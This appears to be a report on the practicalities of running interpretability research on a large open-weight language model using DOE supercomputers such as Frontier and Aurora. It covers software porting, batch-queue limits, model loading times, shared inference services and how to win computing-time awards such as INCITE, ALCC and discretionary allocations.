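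The 405-billion-parameter Llama model is better evidence for the worked study, because each copy ran across two nodes with the same mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism that large interpretability runs use. It also needs about four times as much arithmetic per token as K3.1 Pro. But Llama has conventional attention and no experts, so the test provides little evidence about K3's unusual parts. A team that wants to study a large model on Aurora soon could start with Llama and port K3 later.

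There seems to be no comparable inference figure for Frontier. The Frontier training runs described earlier, in which dense models reached over 30% of peak, are indirect evidence because every training step includes a forward pass.

DOE laboratories have done some interpretability research, but on much smaller models. Rahman, Guha and Menon, in *Understanding LLM Behavior on HPC Data via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a poster for the SC25 supercomputing conference, studied how models handle parallel code. Menon works at Lawrence Livermore, and DOE funded the work. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B filled in missing parts of 126 code snippets, and the researchers switched off SAE features that were often active:

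| Condition | Correct out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 112 |
| With the SAE inserted | 107 |
| A group of random features off | 106 |
| One selected feature off | 102 |
| A group of selected features off | 97 |

Switching off the selected group reduced the number of correct answers by ten, while switching off the random group reduced it by one. This suggests that the selected features helped the model complete the code. The sample is small, though, and inserting the SAE alone reduced the number of correct answers by five.

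The poster also reports a test of a function vector, which is an average activation taken from prompts that contain worked examples. Adding it when the prompt had no examples raised the number of correct answers about data races, a common bug in parallel code, from 149 to 172 out of 262. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt gave 212 correct answers. In a third experiment, adding a direction to CodeGemma 7B's activations made the model write parallel code in 83% of cases.

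Rahman and colleagues don't name the computer they used. Their work shows that DOE researchers are interested in these methods. It doesn't show that the software can handle a model spread over many nodes, because the models they studied have 7 or 8 billion parameters and fit on one GPU.

### What breaks in practice

Installation is the most predictable problem. vLLM's developers initially offered K3 support only as Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it depends on, because the dependencies were too complicated to install separately. Docker normally needs administrator rights, which supercomputer users don't have. Apptainer, which ALCF provides on Aurora, can run many Docker images without them. But an image built for an MI355X or an Nvidia GPU lacks kernels for the GPUs in Frontier or Aurora.

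Frontier's compute nodes have no direct internet connection by default, so a program that tries to download a model or tokenizer when it starts will fail unless the user sets up OLCF's proxy, which relays requests. A team should download K3's files in advance and set its libraries to work offline. ALCF keeps copies of commonly used open models on Aurora's file system, which saves some teams the download.

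How a job is launched can also slow it down considerably. OLCF reports that a script that normally takes about 10 seconds took up to 10 minutes when started with torchrun, PyTorch's usual launcher, because torchrun placed several processes on the same processor core. OLCF recommends using Frontier's launcher, srun, instead. It also advises copying the Python software to each node's local drive, since loading it from a shared home directory is much slower. Jobs also need another setting to avoid a possible deadlock in which the GPUs wait for each other forever.

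For large messages, ALCF's older PyTorch guide recommends one method of performing all-reduces, the sums that complete each activation vector under tensor parallelism. In autumn 2025, ALCF listed a failure in that method and recommended another. Intel may have fixed the failure since, but a team that copied the older settings might not know to check. Users also have to recompile their programs after each major ALCF update, probably twice during a year-long project.

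Numerical differences are harder to notice than crashes. Besides the rounding differences described earlier, Frontier's GPUs treat extremely small 16-bit values as zero in matrix multiplications. This is harmless in BF16, where the cutoff is around 10⁻³⁸, but in FP16, an older 16-bit format, the cutoff is about 0.00006, which is large enough to affect small gradients. BF16 is the safer choice on Frontier, even when a library defaults to FP16.

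Intel plans to add batch-invariant kernels, which give a text the same activations whatever else is in its batch. These would help a team that recomputes activations later, but they wouldn't make Aurora's results identical to an Nvidia GPU's.

### Do facility staff and coding agents shorten ports?

Facility staff already do much of the general work. ALCF compiles vLLM for Aurora and lets users try major updates on part of the machine first. It reported 32 bug fixes in one such update. OLCF and LLNL publish tested PyTorch settings and help users with problems. But the staff serve hundreds of scientific projects, so they can't be expected to port every new language model within weeks of its release.

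Published ports suggest that skilled developers can now work very quickly. Developers made the DeepSeek V4 improvements in 31 sets of code changes over those 26 days. An outside programmer published a faster version of FlashKDA for Nvidia's H100, and vLLM's developers tested it on a newer GPU within a day. Both projects involved current hardware that companies have strong commercial reasons to support, so they may not be useful for predicting how long a port to the five-year-old MI250X would take.

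There is less evidence about coding agents on DOE machines. Globus Labs publishes a version of the ExaServe guide for agents but doesn't report how much time this saves. Agents should be fairly good at this kind of port because they can check their work against correct results. An agent can run each layer on a rented Nvidia server and on Frontier, compare the activations, and revise the code until they match.

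The whole worked study could run on rented GPUs for roughly $5,600 to $18,500, about the cost of a few weeks of a skilled engineer's time. Porting K3.1 Pro to Frontier or Aurora for that study alone would make little sense unless agents reduced the work to days. Porting makes more sense for a team planning a suite that would cost millions of dollars on rented GPUs, or for a group of teams that would share the code.

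## Do batch queues and time limits suit trial-and-error research?

Batch queues suit activation capture and SAE training, which can run for hours unattended. They work poorly for exploratory research, where each result determines the next experiment and a researcher wants answers in minutes. Frontier's main queue limits a job large enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro to two hours, including the time needed to load the model. Both machines also have queues where a job could keep the model loaded for a day or a week, but a team can't choose when such a job will start.

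### How a batch queue works

Supercomputer users submit a job, which is a script that states how many nodes it needs and for how long (its wall time). A program called a scheduler decides when the job starts and kills it at the time limit, even if it has not finished.

The simplest scheduling rule is first come, first served, but it wastes nodes. If the next job needs 6,000 nodes and only 4,000 are free, those 4,000 sit idle until other jobs finish. Schedulers therefore backfill, starting smaller jobs on the idle nodes if this won't delay the large one. If the large job can't start for three hours, an eight-node job with a two-hour limit can run immediately, while one with a 24-hour limit may have to wait.

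Many clusters can run an eight-node job, but few can run a 5,000-node one, so DOE wants its leadership machines to run mostly very large jobs. Frontier's 2024 target was for jobs requesting at least a fifth of the machine to use at least 35% of node-hours. OLCF reports that they used 57.55%.

### The limits on Frontier and Aurora

Frontier ranks jobs mainly by how long they have waited. According to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, the scheduler treats the largest jobs as if they had joined the queue several days earlier.

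| Frontier queue | Nodes | Longest run | Head start | Limit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main (batch) | 1 to 91 | 2 hours | None | Four jobs competing to start, across all sizes |
| Main | 92 to 183 | 6 hours | None | Same |
| Main | 184 to 1,881 | 12 hours | None | Same |
| Main | 1,882 to 5,644 | 12 hours | 4 days | Same |
| Main | 5,645 to 9,472 | 12 hours | 8 days | Same |
| Extended | 1 to 64 | 24 hours | None listed | One running, one competing to start |
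| Debug | Any size | 2 hours | Higher priority than other jobs of its size | One job in total |

A job on 4 to 16 nodes, enough for one copy of K3.1 Pro, falls in the first row and could also use the extended queue. The debug option is useful for testing capture code but not for running the study itself, because OLCF prohibits production work there.

Aurora treats small jobs quite differently, as ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora* shows:

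| Aurora queue | Nodes | Longest run | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 1 to 2 | 1 hour | One job per user |
| Debug-scaling | 2 to 256 | 1 hour | One job per user |
| Capacity | 1 to 16 | 7 days | Two running jobs per user, 512 nodes for all jobs together |
| Production, small | 256 to 1,024 | 12 hours | Ten jobs per project running or gaining priority |
| Production, medium | 1,025 to 1,999 | 18 hours | Same |
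| Production, large | 2,000 to 10,624 | 24 hours | Same |

The capacity queue suits models that need 4 to 16 nodes. But for jobs that need 17 to 255 nodes, Aurora's regular queues offer only one-hour debugging runs. Full fine-tuning of K3.1 Pro would need about 93 Aurora nodes, so a team would have to fit its run into an hour, request 256 nodes, or ask for an exception.

Aurora's priority rules also favour large jobs. ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* adds that shorter jobs gain priority faster, so requesting the full seven days probably means a longer wait.

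### Work that suits the queue

The worked study fits within these limits. On 64 Frontier nodes, capturing one layer's activations would take 7 to 16 hours and training the SAE about three more, so both steps could run in a single 24-hour job in the extended queue. On 16 Aurora nodes, capture would take 9 to 19 hours and training about four, far below the capacity queue's limit.

Larger projects benefit because the queue gives large jobs priority. Training the suite of 279 SAEs, three for every layer of K3.1 Pro, takes about 55,000 Frontier node-hours. The SAEs don't depend on each other, so a team can train hundreds at once. It could train the whole suite in three 12-hour jobs of 1,882 nodes each, and each job would get a four-day head start in the queue.

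Time limits do little harm to this work because a program can save its progress and continue in a later job. Frontier's scheduler, Slurm, can send a job a warning signal a few minutes before the limit, and the job's script can then save a checkpoint. The worked study's SAE and its optimizer averages take up about 180 GB, which Frontier could write in seconds at the 1% share of storage speed assumed earlier. A capture job only has to record which texts it has finished to resume later.

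### How long does loading take?

Every new job has to load about 1.56 TB of weights into its GPUs before the first experiment. At 1% of peak read speed, Frontier's Orion file system could deliver them in about 28 seconds, and Aurora's Flare in about four minutes.

The software that loads a model is usually slower than the storage it reads from. In the Fiotto-Kaufman et al. test mentioned earlier, Llama 3.1 8B took 5 to 21 seconds to load. If its weights took up 16 GB, that is about 0.8 to 3.2 GB a second. If eight Frontier nodes each loaded at that rate in parallel, K3.1 Pro would take one to four minutes. The program also has to import its libraries, connect 64 processes and perhaps compile kernels. Argonne warns users of its inference service to expect 10 to 15 minutes when they call a model that isn't loaded, and the service's models are much smaller than K3.1 Pro.

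If K3.1 Pro also takes 10 to 15 minutes to load, that is 8% to 13% of a two-hour Frontier job and 17% to 25% of a one-hour Aurora job. This overhead is tolerable, and on eight nodes it uses at most two node-hours.

Careless loading could use up the job's entire time limit. If each of the 64 devices on eight Frontier nodes read all the files to find its own part, the job would read 100 TB, which would take half an hour at the same share of Orion. Loading this way on four Aurora nodes using Flare would take over three hours. The repeated reads can be avoided if each device reads only its own part, or if one process broadcasts the weights, as in the Aurora training runs by Vooturi and colleagues.

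Crashes, which are common in trial-and-error work, also force a reload of the weights. On Frontier, each of the eight nodes could copy its 195 GB share of the weights to its local flash drives at the start of the job. At the drives' listed speeds, writing the copy takes about 100 seconds, and reading it back after a crash takes about 35 seconds.

### A week of exploratory work

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether K3.1 Pro represents that it is being tested. The first experiment trains a probe on a few hundred prompts. If the probe works, the second experiment adds its direction to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the researcher might try another layer or check whether the prompts were too similar. Each experiment takes seconds or minutes of computing, and the researcher can't write the third before seeing the result of the second.

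If every two-hour job on eight Frontier nodes waits three hours to start, a researcher who requests an interactive job at 9 a.m. on Monday gets the nodes at noon and has the model loaded by 12:15. Fixing a bug in the steering code takes another half hour. At 2 p.m. the scheduler ends the job, perhaps while the first interesting result is still coming in. A second job requested then would start at 5 p.m.

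With one session a day, the researcher has the model for about nine hours a week and uses 80 node-hours. Requesting the second job earlier could help, but it might start at 3 a.m. and would use up the project's node-hours even if nobody was there to work.

The longer queues would help much more. A 24-hour extended job on eight Frontier nodes could load K3.1 Pro once and keep it available for experiments all day, using 192 node-hours. One capacity job on Aurora could do the same from Monday to Friday, using 960 node-hours. ExaServe, the Aurora software described earlier, could serve the model, though a team would need to add access to activations and a working port of K3. A single node failure could also end the session, and ALCF describes node failures on Aurora as "a fact of life".

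The model would sit idle between the user's queries for most of those node-hours. That is wasteful by the facility's standards, but 960 node-hours is only about what capturing one layer could take on Frontier, and it would give a researcher a week of quick answers. Renting is clearly easier for one researcher exploring one model. Two servers with eight H200 GPUs each would cost about $1,900 for a 40-hour working week at $3 per GPU-hour, with no queue and no months-long wait for an award.

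### How long do jobs wait?

The three-hour wait in this example is an assumption, and most of the available evidence on wait times comes from other machines. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) studied supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). On most of them, large jobs waited much longer than small ones. Many of the machines would have needed to be 10% to 20% larger to start 95% of jobs immediately. The longer wait for large jobs may not occur on Frontier, which gives its largest jobs a head start in the queue.

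Small, short jobs compete with many others for gaps in the schedule. *CQTwin* (Xu, Kurkure and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2023 records of Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine. Jobs requesting eight or fewer nodes made up 69% of submissions but under 6% of the requested computing. On average, jobs used only 17% of their requested time. Requesting 40 minutes instead of a precautionary two hours may let a researcher's job start sooner, because it fits into more gaps.

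Submitting many copies of a job can lengthen the wait for the later ones. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) found a strong correlation on France's Jean Zay supercomputer between a job's wait and its place in a batch of identical jobs, above 0.8 for more than 40% of jobs. The study attributes this to a mechanism that slows bulk submissions. Frontier and Aurora may not share that mechanism, though both limit how many jobs can compete at once.

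*An LLM-enabled Workflow for Understanding and Evolving HPC Scheduling Practices* (Borch, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) examines over 1.5 million jobs on Frontier and argues that AI and near-real-time work challenges the usual assumptions of job schedulers. For Aurora, ALCF (2026) has published job records from January to mid-July. A team could use them to check the waits for 4-to-16-node capacity jobs, which would be a better guide than anything from Polaris or Jean Zay.

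### Getting more from each job

One remedy is to bundle experiments. A job on 184 Frontier nodes can hold 23 eight-node copies of K3.1 Pro and run for 12 hours instead of two. Each copy could test a different layer, steering strength or set of features. Bundling works well for checking an SAE's features, because the researcher can list thousands of tests in advance. It is less useful for early exploration, because the first few results may show that most of the planned experiments are pointless.

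Larger bundles can use too many node-hours for loading. A job on 1,888 nodes gets a four-day head start in the queue and holds 236 copies of the model, so it could finish the worked study's capture in 14 to 32 minutes. But if loading took 10 to 15 minutes, it would add about 310 to 470 node-hours to a capture that needs only 450 to 1,000. On 64 nodes, loading would add at most 16 node-hours.

Workflow tools can run many small tasks inside one job. *A Performance Analysis of Task Scheduling for UQ Workflows on HPC Systems* (2025) compared Slurm with HyperQueue, which requests nodes from Slurm once and then schedules the tasks itself. HyperQueue avoided Slurm's start-up overhead for each task and was about three times as fast in its best case. For K3.1 Pro, the tasks should be requests to a server that is already running, because a task that started a new program would have to load the model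 again.

A team can also reserve nodes for set hours. Reserving eight Frontier nodes for eight hours a day, five days a week, would use 320 node-hours a week. OLCF charges for the whole reserved period and cancels a reservation if activity falls below 50% for more than 30 minutes. A researcher who pauses to think for longer than that could lose the nodes, so the team should ask beforehand whether a loaded but idle model counts as activity. OLCF recommends reservations only for work that needs a guaranteed time, such as a live demonstration, and suggests requesting higher priority for work that just needs quick results. ALCF requires at least five business days' notice, which is fine for a planned week of experiments but too slow for following up a surprising result.

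An AI agent could also do some of the exploring. It could read each result and choose the next experiment at any hour, so unpredictable start times would matter much less. But the agent in *AuditBench* sometimes failed to use good evidence, so a researcher would still need to check its conclusions and probably repeat some of its experiments.

### Argonne's inference endpoints

Argonne already runs a service that keeps models loaded for many users. *FIRST* (2025) describes the software behind it, which had handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users on Sophia, a 24-node cluster. ALCF reserves ten Sophia nodes for inference. Five keep popular models loaded at all times, and the other five load models on request and unload them after two idle hours.

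Salim (2026), in *ALCF Inference Service*, lists the service's hardware:

| System | Inference nodes | Processors per node |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 10 | 8 Nvidia A100 GPUs, 40 GB each |
| Metis | 6 | 16 SambaNova accelerators |
| Minerva | 8 | 8 Nvidia B200 GPUs, 180 GB each |
| Tara | 672 | 4 Nvidia GH200 GPUs, 96 GB each |

The largest model in Salim's catalogue is Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters. The catalogue also includes Nemotron 3 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but no Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek models. Two Minerva nodes would have enough memory for K3.1 Pro's weights.

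Users can send the service text or images and get back text, or get embeddings from models built to produce them. They can't attach a hook, read activations from a chosen layer or add a steering vector. Oak Ridge has a similar service, for which OLCF lists only text, vision and embedding functions.

These services could still help with other parts of an interpretability study, such as labelling SAE features. ALCF accepts files of up to 150,000 requests from projects with an allocation, and its sample report shows a batch running at about 3,900 tokens a second. At that speed, labelling a million features at 4,000 tokens per feature would take about 12 days. The sample doesn't show how fast any particular model runs, so a team should time a small batch first.

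### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The shared service NDIF gives researchers the access to model internals that Argonne's endpoints lack. An edit changes only the activations for the request that contains it, not the stored weights, so the next user gets the original model.

NDIF's *The Fabric* contrasts NDIF with traditional supercomputers, which allocate nodes in large blocks and don't naturally let users share a loaded model. An NDIF task can take a fraction of a second. If 30 researchers each ran 100 five-second experiments a day, together they would need about four hours of one model's time. Keeping one shared eight-node copy loaded for an eight-hour day would use 64 node-hours, while giving each researcher a separate copy would use 1,920.

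NDIF is open now and free for researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator. It runs on Delta, an NSF-funded cluster in Illinois with H200 and A40 GPUs, and, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, also uses the newer DeltaAI cluster. The largest model named in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, about a seventh the size of K3.1 Pro. NDIF can load other models on request, but K3.1 Pro would need two eight-GPU H200 servers to itself. A shared service is also unsuitable for capturing 43 TB of activations, so NDIF would complement a batch allocation rather than replace it.

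DOE could offer something similar for very large models. Keeping one copy of K3.1 Pro loaded on eight Frontier nodes all year would take about 70,000 node-hours, or less than 0.1% of the machine's capacity. Argonne may be a more practical place to start. Its Sophia system already runs vLLM on Nvidia GPUs, so *vLLM-Lens* might work there with few changes. ALCF also invites users to ask about private model deployments. A safety team could request a private deployment of a model the service already offers, with activation access, and measure how much faster its experiments run.

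## Can a safety team win time through INCITE, ALCC or discretionary awards?

A safety team's best chance is a discretionary award, because the worked study needs only about a thousand Frontier node-hours. INCITE, the largest programme, normally expects requests of at least 100,000 node-hours, and ALCC favours work that a DOE research office already wants. A large suite of SAEs could be big enough for INCITE, but INCITE's 2026 awards seem to include no project on AI safety or the internals of language models.

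### The three routes

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) and ALCC (the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge) award computing time through yearly competitions. ASCR is DOE's office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research. The directors of the two computing facilities, OLCF for Frontier and ALCF for Aurora, also award time at their own discretion.

| | INCITE | ALCC | Discretionary |
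|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Frontier and Aurora | Up to 60% | 10% to 30% | Part of what remains |
| Award size | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per machine, sometimes more | "Small-medium", with a maximum request | "Generally small" |
| Latest deadline | 15 June 2026 | 26 January 2026 | None |
| Decision | November 2026 | Late May 2026 | Up to the facility |
| Time available | Calendar year 2027 | July 2026 to June 2027 | Up to the facility |
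| Longest award | Three years, renewed yearly | Three years, renewed yearly | Up to the facility |
| What counts most | Potential impact | Relevance to DOE's mission, technical merit, computing plan | Preparing code, or the facility's own goals |
| Outside funding | Not a factor | Required | Not stated |

An INCITE proposal has a 15-page narrative. According to INCITE, applicants typically spend about four pages on significance, six on objectives and milestones, and five on the technical case. A separate table lists the node-hours, storage, software, dates and dependencies for each milestone. Panels of outside experts judge the research, and facility staff judge whether the team can use the machine effectively. A committee of facility managers and the INCITE manager then chooses the winning projects. Researchers from any country can apply. Each winning project gets its own scientific and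 technical support from the facility, which would be very useful to a team porting Kimi K3.1 Pro.

ALCC applications also require a 15-page narrative and a milestone table. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* estimates that ALCC will have 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora for 2026–27. Outside experts and facility staff review the proposals, but DOE programme managers choose which to accept.

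Discretionary awards have the fewest published rules. DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ* describes them as small, exploratory allocations for testing, developing and scaling code, which a facility can also use to advance its strategic goals. It gives no standard size, length or decision time, so a team has to ask the facility. INCITE describes its awards as often 100 times larger than those of more widely available programmes. If that holds for discretionary awards, they would be roughly 5,000 to 20,000 node-hours.

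### How many applicants succeed

For 2026, INCITE (2025) received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours and made 75 awards, a success rate of 52%. The awards total roughly 70 million node-hours, about half the amount requested.

New applicants probably succeed less than 52% of the time, because at least 19 of the awards renewed existing projects. If every renewal succeeded, the rate for new proposals was 45% if the 143 proposals include renewals and 39% if they don't. Those are good odds for an award this large, but they apply only to teams that thought INCITE was worth applying for, most of which run established simulation codes.

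ALCC awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time* (2025). ALCF hosts 25 of the projects on Aurora or Polaris. The average award is about 680,000 node-hours, so ALCC's "small-medium" awards are still hundreds of times larger than the worked study.

### Has anyone won time for this kind of research?

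The project descriptions in INCITE (2026) are mostly about physics, chemistry, biology, materials and engineering. These five come closest to research on language models or trustworthy AI:

| Project | Lead investigator | Node-hours | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT: A Large-Scale Foundation Model for Advancing Science | Rick Stevens, Argonne | 3 million on Aurora, 75,000 on Polaris | Trains scientific language models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters |
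| Mechanistic Large Language Model for Biological Network Reasoning | Daniel Jacobson, Oak Ridge | 750,000 on Frontier | Fine-tunes Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, on biological networks |
| Building SOTA Foundation Models for Precision and Preventive Medicine | Silvia Crivelli, Lawrence Berkeley | 700,000 on Frontier, 100,000 on Aurora | Trains a 100-billion-parameter model on veterans' health records |
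| Trustworthy multiscale adaptive probabilistic turbulence foundation models | Pei Zhang, Oak Ridge | 650,000 on Frontier | Trains a model of turbulent flow |
| Predicting Evolutionary Pathways with Foundational Genome-Scale Language Models | Azton Wells, Argonne | 400,000 on Aurora | Trains a model on DNA sequences |

Some project titles sound closer to interpretability than the projects are. "Mechanistic" refers to mechanisms in cells, and "trustworthy" describes a model of turbulence. Crivelli's project is the closest because it will also develop explainability techniques so doctors can interpret the model's output.

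Jacobson's award is encouraging because it shows that INCITE will give a team hundreds of thousands of node-hours to fine-tune a large open-weight model on Frontier. Maverick has only a seventh as many parameters as K3.1 Pro, but much of the software work would be similar.

The list doesn't show whether safety teams applied and lost or never applied. It seems more likely that they never applied, since most interpretability studies are far too small for INCITE.

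Apart from AuroraGPT, the only computer science project on the list is a JPMorgan Chase study of how well a quantum optimization algorithm performs. It received 200,000 node-hours on Aurora and 40,000 on Polaris. Interpretability research also studies how an algorithm behaves, so the award is a useful precedent. The bank's team included an Argonne researcher, and a safety team might want to include one too.

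### The worked study is too small for INCITE

INCITE may reject requests below 20% of its average award. INCITE gives a range for that average rather than a single figure, so the cutoff could be from 100,000 to 400,000 node-hours. The Frontier awards for 2026 average about 740,000 node-hours, which would put the cutoff near 150,000. The cutoff is somewhat flexible in practice, since a chemistry project at the University of California, Los Angeles received 150,000 node-hours on Aurora, slightly less than 20% of that machine's average.

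The table compares possible projects on K3.1 Pro with that cutoff. Ideal sparse kernels reduce SAE training by a factor of six.

| Project | Frontier node-hours, dense training | With ideal sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Worked study | 650 to 1,200 | 480 to 1,030 |
| SAEs for three sites in every layer | 55,000 | 9,000 |
| The same at five sparsity levels | 270,000 | 45,000 |
| The same with 16 billion tokens | 1.5 million | 250,000 |

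The suite with five sparsity levels needs more than 150,000 node-hours only if the team trains it without sparse kernels, which is inefficient. INCITE's reviewers check whether a request is reasonable, so the team would have to explain why it couldn't use them, perhaps because it had tested them on Frontier's AMD GPUs and found them slow. Only the largest suite needs more than 150,000 node-hours even with sparse kernels.

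One of INCITE's two exceptions for smaller requests covers algorithm development and other computer science that briefly needs a large fraction of the machine's computing, memory or network. A team could capture the worked study's activations this way, using a fifth of Frontier for about half an hour. But 64 nodes would capture them overnight, so the team would have trouble explaining why it needed more nodes.

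Memory requirements don't make a better case for an award, since even full fine-tuning of K3.1 Pro needs only about 2% of Frontier's nodes. A single SAE would fill a fifth of Frontier's GPU memory only if it had over 4 billion features, more than 100 times as many as the largest published SAE.

The other exception covers projects that clearly need some other part of the machine's architecture or infrastructure, and storage may be the best case for it. Saving activations from three sites in every layer over 3 billion tokens takes 12 PB, which would cost about $240,000 a month in cloud storage at an assumed $20 per terabyte. A team could propose a shared library of activations for outside researchers who can't run K3.1 Pro. The team would have to explain why saving the activations is better than recomputing them, and would need an exemption from Frontier's 90-day deletion rule.

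### Could an ensemble of SAEs qualify?

In addition to setting a minimum number of node-hours, INCITE expects most projects to use about 20% or more of at least one major resource, such as compute, memory, network or disk, or to have an architectural need that only its machines can meet. One SAE won't come close to 20%, but INCITE says that ensembles, meaning large sets of separate or loosely connected runs, may count towards this.

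The largest suite in the table above has 1,395 SAEs. At two Frontier nodes each, they would occupy 28% of the machine and finish in about 45 twelve-hour jobs. The main risk to speed is that all the SAEs would read activations from the same file system.

INCITE has accepted similar plans in other fields. Randy Churchill of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory received 600,000 Frontier node-hours to run over a million plasma simulations and train an AI model on the results, which are expected to exceed 300 PB. Rodrigo Freitas of MIT received about 545,000 to calculate over 2,500 phase diagrams for metal alloys and publish them all. A public suite of SAEs for the largest open-weight models would resemble Freitas's project in that one team computes a reference collection for many others to use.

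INCITE also encourages community proposals, in which a field agrees on a single plan for a major problem. It discourages umbrella proposals that only bundle unrelated studies to reach the minimum size. Ten safety groups that each wanted 15,000 node-hours for their own experiments would therefore be a poor fit, but they could jointly propose one suite that they all intended to use.

Reviewers who know the field will probably ask whether anyone should train such a suite before SAEs reliably beat simpler methods. A proposal would be stronger if it included a smaller first stage, such as testing whether the SAEs help auditors find hidden flaws, and made the full suite depend on the result.

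### Measured scaling

INCITE asks applicants for direct evidence of how well their production code scales, preferably from their own tests on problems like those they plan to study. Results from a related code are much less useful. A team that plans to study K3.1 Pro therefore needs a working port before it applies.

One standard test, strong scaling, keeps the total work fixed and measures how much faster it finishes on more nodes. The other, weak scaling, gives every node the same amount of work and checks whether the running time stays level as the number of nodes grows. For AI projects, INCITE's *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors* suggest plotting samples per second against the number of nodes.

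The SAE suite suits weak scaling. If one SAE on two nodes takes ten minutes for a given number of tokens, 1,000 SAEs on 2,000 nodes should take about the same time, unless reading the data slows them down. Ten-minute tests on 100, 600 and 2,400 nodes would use about 520 node-hours. The optimistic estimate for the whole worked study is only slightly higher, so a discretionary award large enough for these tests might also cover the study.

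### Do fixed milestones suit safety research?

INCITE's slow calendar is a serious problem for research on new models. The deadline for 2027 time has passed. If INCITE keeps the same dates, a team that applies by June 2027 will get time in January 2028, 14 months after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro came out four months after K3, so by 2028 it may be several versions behind. The proposal could name "the largest open-weight model available" rather than K3.1 Pro, but then its scaling measurements might not apply to that model.

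Milestones also have to describe specific runs and the node-hours they need. That is easy for a suite of SAEs but much harder for exploratory work, where each experiment depends on the previous result. A team could reserve some node-hours for follow-up experiments, but it could say little about them in advance.

Other sciences have this problem too, and INCITE allows for some of it. Teams report both planned and unplanned accomplishments when they apply for renewal. They can add milestones for the coming year if they mark them as new, and they can change the software if they provide new performance data. INCITE expects teams to discuss significant changes of scope with their programme manager first. These rules are flexible enough for a team to replace K3.1 Pro with a newer model in a project's second year, but not for a researcher to change direction every week.

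The reviewers may also be hard to convince. INCITE asks applicants to make their case both to specialists and to scientists comparing proposals from different fields, so a safety team would have to explain to physicists and biologists why its work matters. INCITE welcomes AI proposals but particularly encourages those that use data to make discoveries in science and engineering. Research on AI itself isn't excluded, but a proposal might do better if it also examined the scientific models that DOE is building.

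INCITE's early-career track should help some applicants. It reserves 10% of the available time for researchers who have never led an INCITE project and who earned a PhD within the past ten years (on or after 31 December 2016 for the 2027 awards). Their proposals go through the same reviews as others, but the committee considers them separately. Fourteen of the 2026 awards came from this track. Interpretability is a young field, so many of its researchers should qualify, though those without a PhD apparently don't.

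Keeping work secret could also cost a team money, because INCITE charges the full cost of computing if a team designates its data or results as proprietary. A safety team might want to withhold a method that removes a model's refusals, for example, with no commercial motive. It should ask INCITE before applying whether that would count as proprietary.

### ALCC has no stated minimum but a narrower mission

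ALCC's rules set a maximum request but no minimum, and applicants don't have to prove that their code scales. According to DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*, applicants enter their request in millions of node-hours, which suggests that DOE expects projects larger than the worked study, whose entry would be about 0.001. Applicants also state how many nodes each run will use, how long it will take and how they worked this out, so they need at least a small benchmark.

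ALCC's main obstacle is its mission. It supports high-risk, high-payoff work directly related to DOE's mission, responses to national emergencies, and efforts to broaden the community that can use leadership computers. A safety team that had never used a supercomputer could argue that it would broaden the community. But it would also have to link its work to one of these DOE programmes:

- Advanced Scientific Computing Research
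- Basic Energy Sciences
- Biological and Environmental Research
- Fusion Energy Sciences
- High Energy Physics
- Nuclear Physics
- Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy
- Fossil Energy and Carbon Management
- Nuclear Energy
- The National Nuclear Security Administration

The first is the natural choice because it funds research on computing itself. The last might be interested in whether AI models can be trusted in security work.

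A team needs approved funding for the whole length of the award, but the money doesn't have to come from DOE, and a foundation grant could presumably count. Applicants must also name a programme manager or sponsor, and DOE warns that projects without input from the sponsoring programme "will not be competitive." For a privately funded safety team, this sponsorship requirement may be harder to meet than any technical one. The lead investigator must belong to a university, laboratory, agency or company, so a non-profit group may not qualify.

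Working with a DOE researcher, such as Menon at Lawrence Livermore, would help with most of these requirements.

ALCC's calendar is faster than INCITE's. If DOE repeats last year's schedule, the next deadline will be in late January 2027 and the awards will start that July. But DOE takes back a percentage of unused time twice a year, and the first reduction this cycle is on 1 November. A team that spent July to October porting K3.1 Pro could lose node-hours before it started its main runs.

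### What a discretionary award could pay for

A discretionary award avoids most of these problems. Teams can apply at any time and don't need to find 100,000 node-hours of work. The estimated low end of 5,000 Frontier node-hours would cover all of the following:

| Work on K3.1 Pro | Frontier node-hours |
|---|---|
| The worked study, at the high estimate | 1,200 |
| Scaling tests for an INCITE proposal | 520 |
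| Fifteen 24-hour interactive sessions on eight nodes | 2,880 |
| Total | 4,600 |

The other 400 node-hours would allow some debugging, though a difficult port could easily use more.

A facility might still reject the request, because discretionary time is mainly for preparing code and the worked study is a complete research project. A team could honestly present the study as both research and code preparation, since capturing 3 billion tokens is a realistic test of software it would later use at larger scale. OLCF and ALCF both run language models for their users, so they may also see value in understanding those models better.

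Joining an existing project may be easier still. On Aurora, the worked study would take about 200 to 370 node-hours, around 0.01% of AuroraGPT's allocation. A safety team could offer to study AuroraGPT's models, or compare Llama 4 Maverick before and after Jacobson's biological fine-tuning. Those projects would have to agree, and their models are smaller than K3.1 Pro. But the team would learn to use the machine without first writing a full proposal.

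ALCF also has a newer programme, APEX, which is for projects that apply AI methods to a scientific field in new ways. It would therefore suit a study of what a biology or physics model has learned better than a study of deception in Kimi. According to insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026), decisions are due a month after the deadline and projects start on 1 May. They last two years, with a review after the first.

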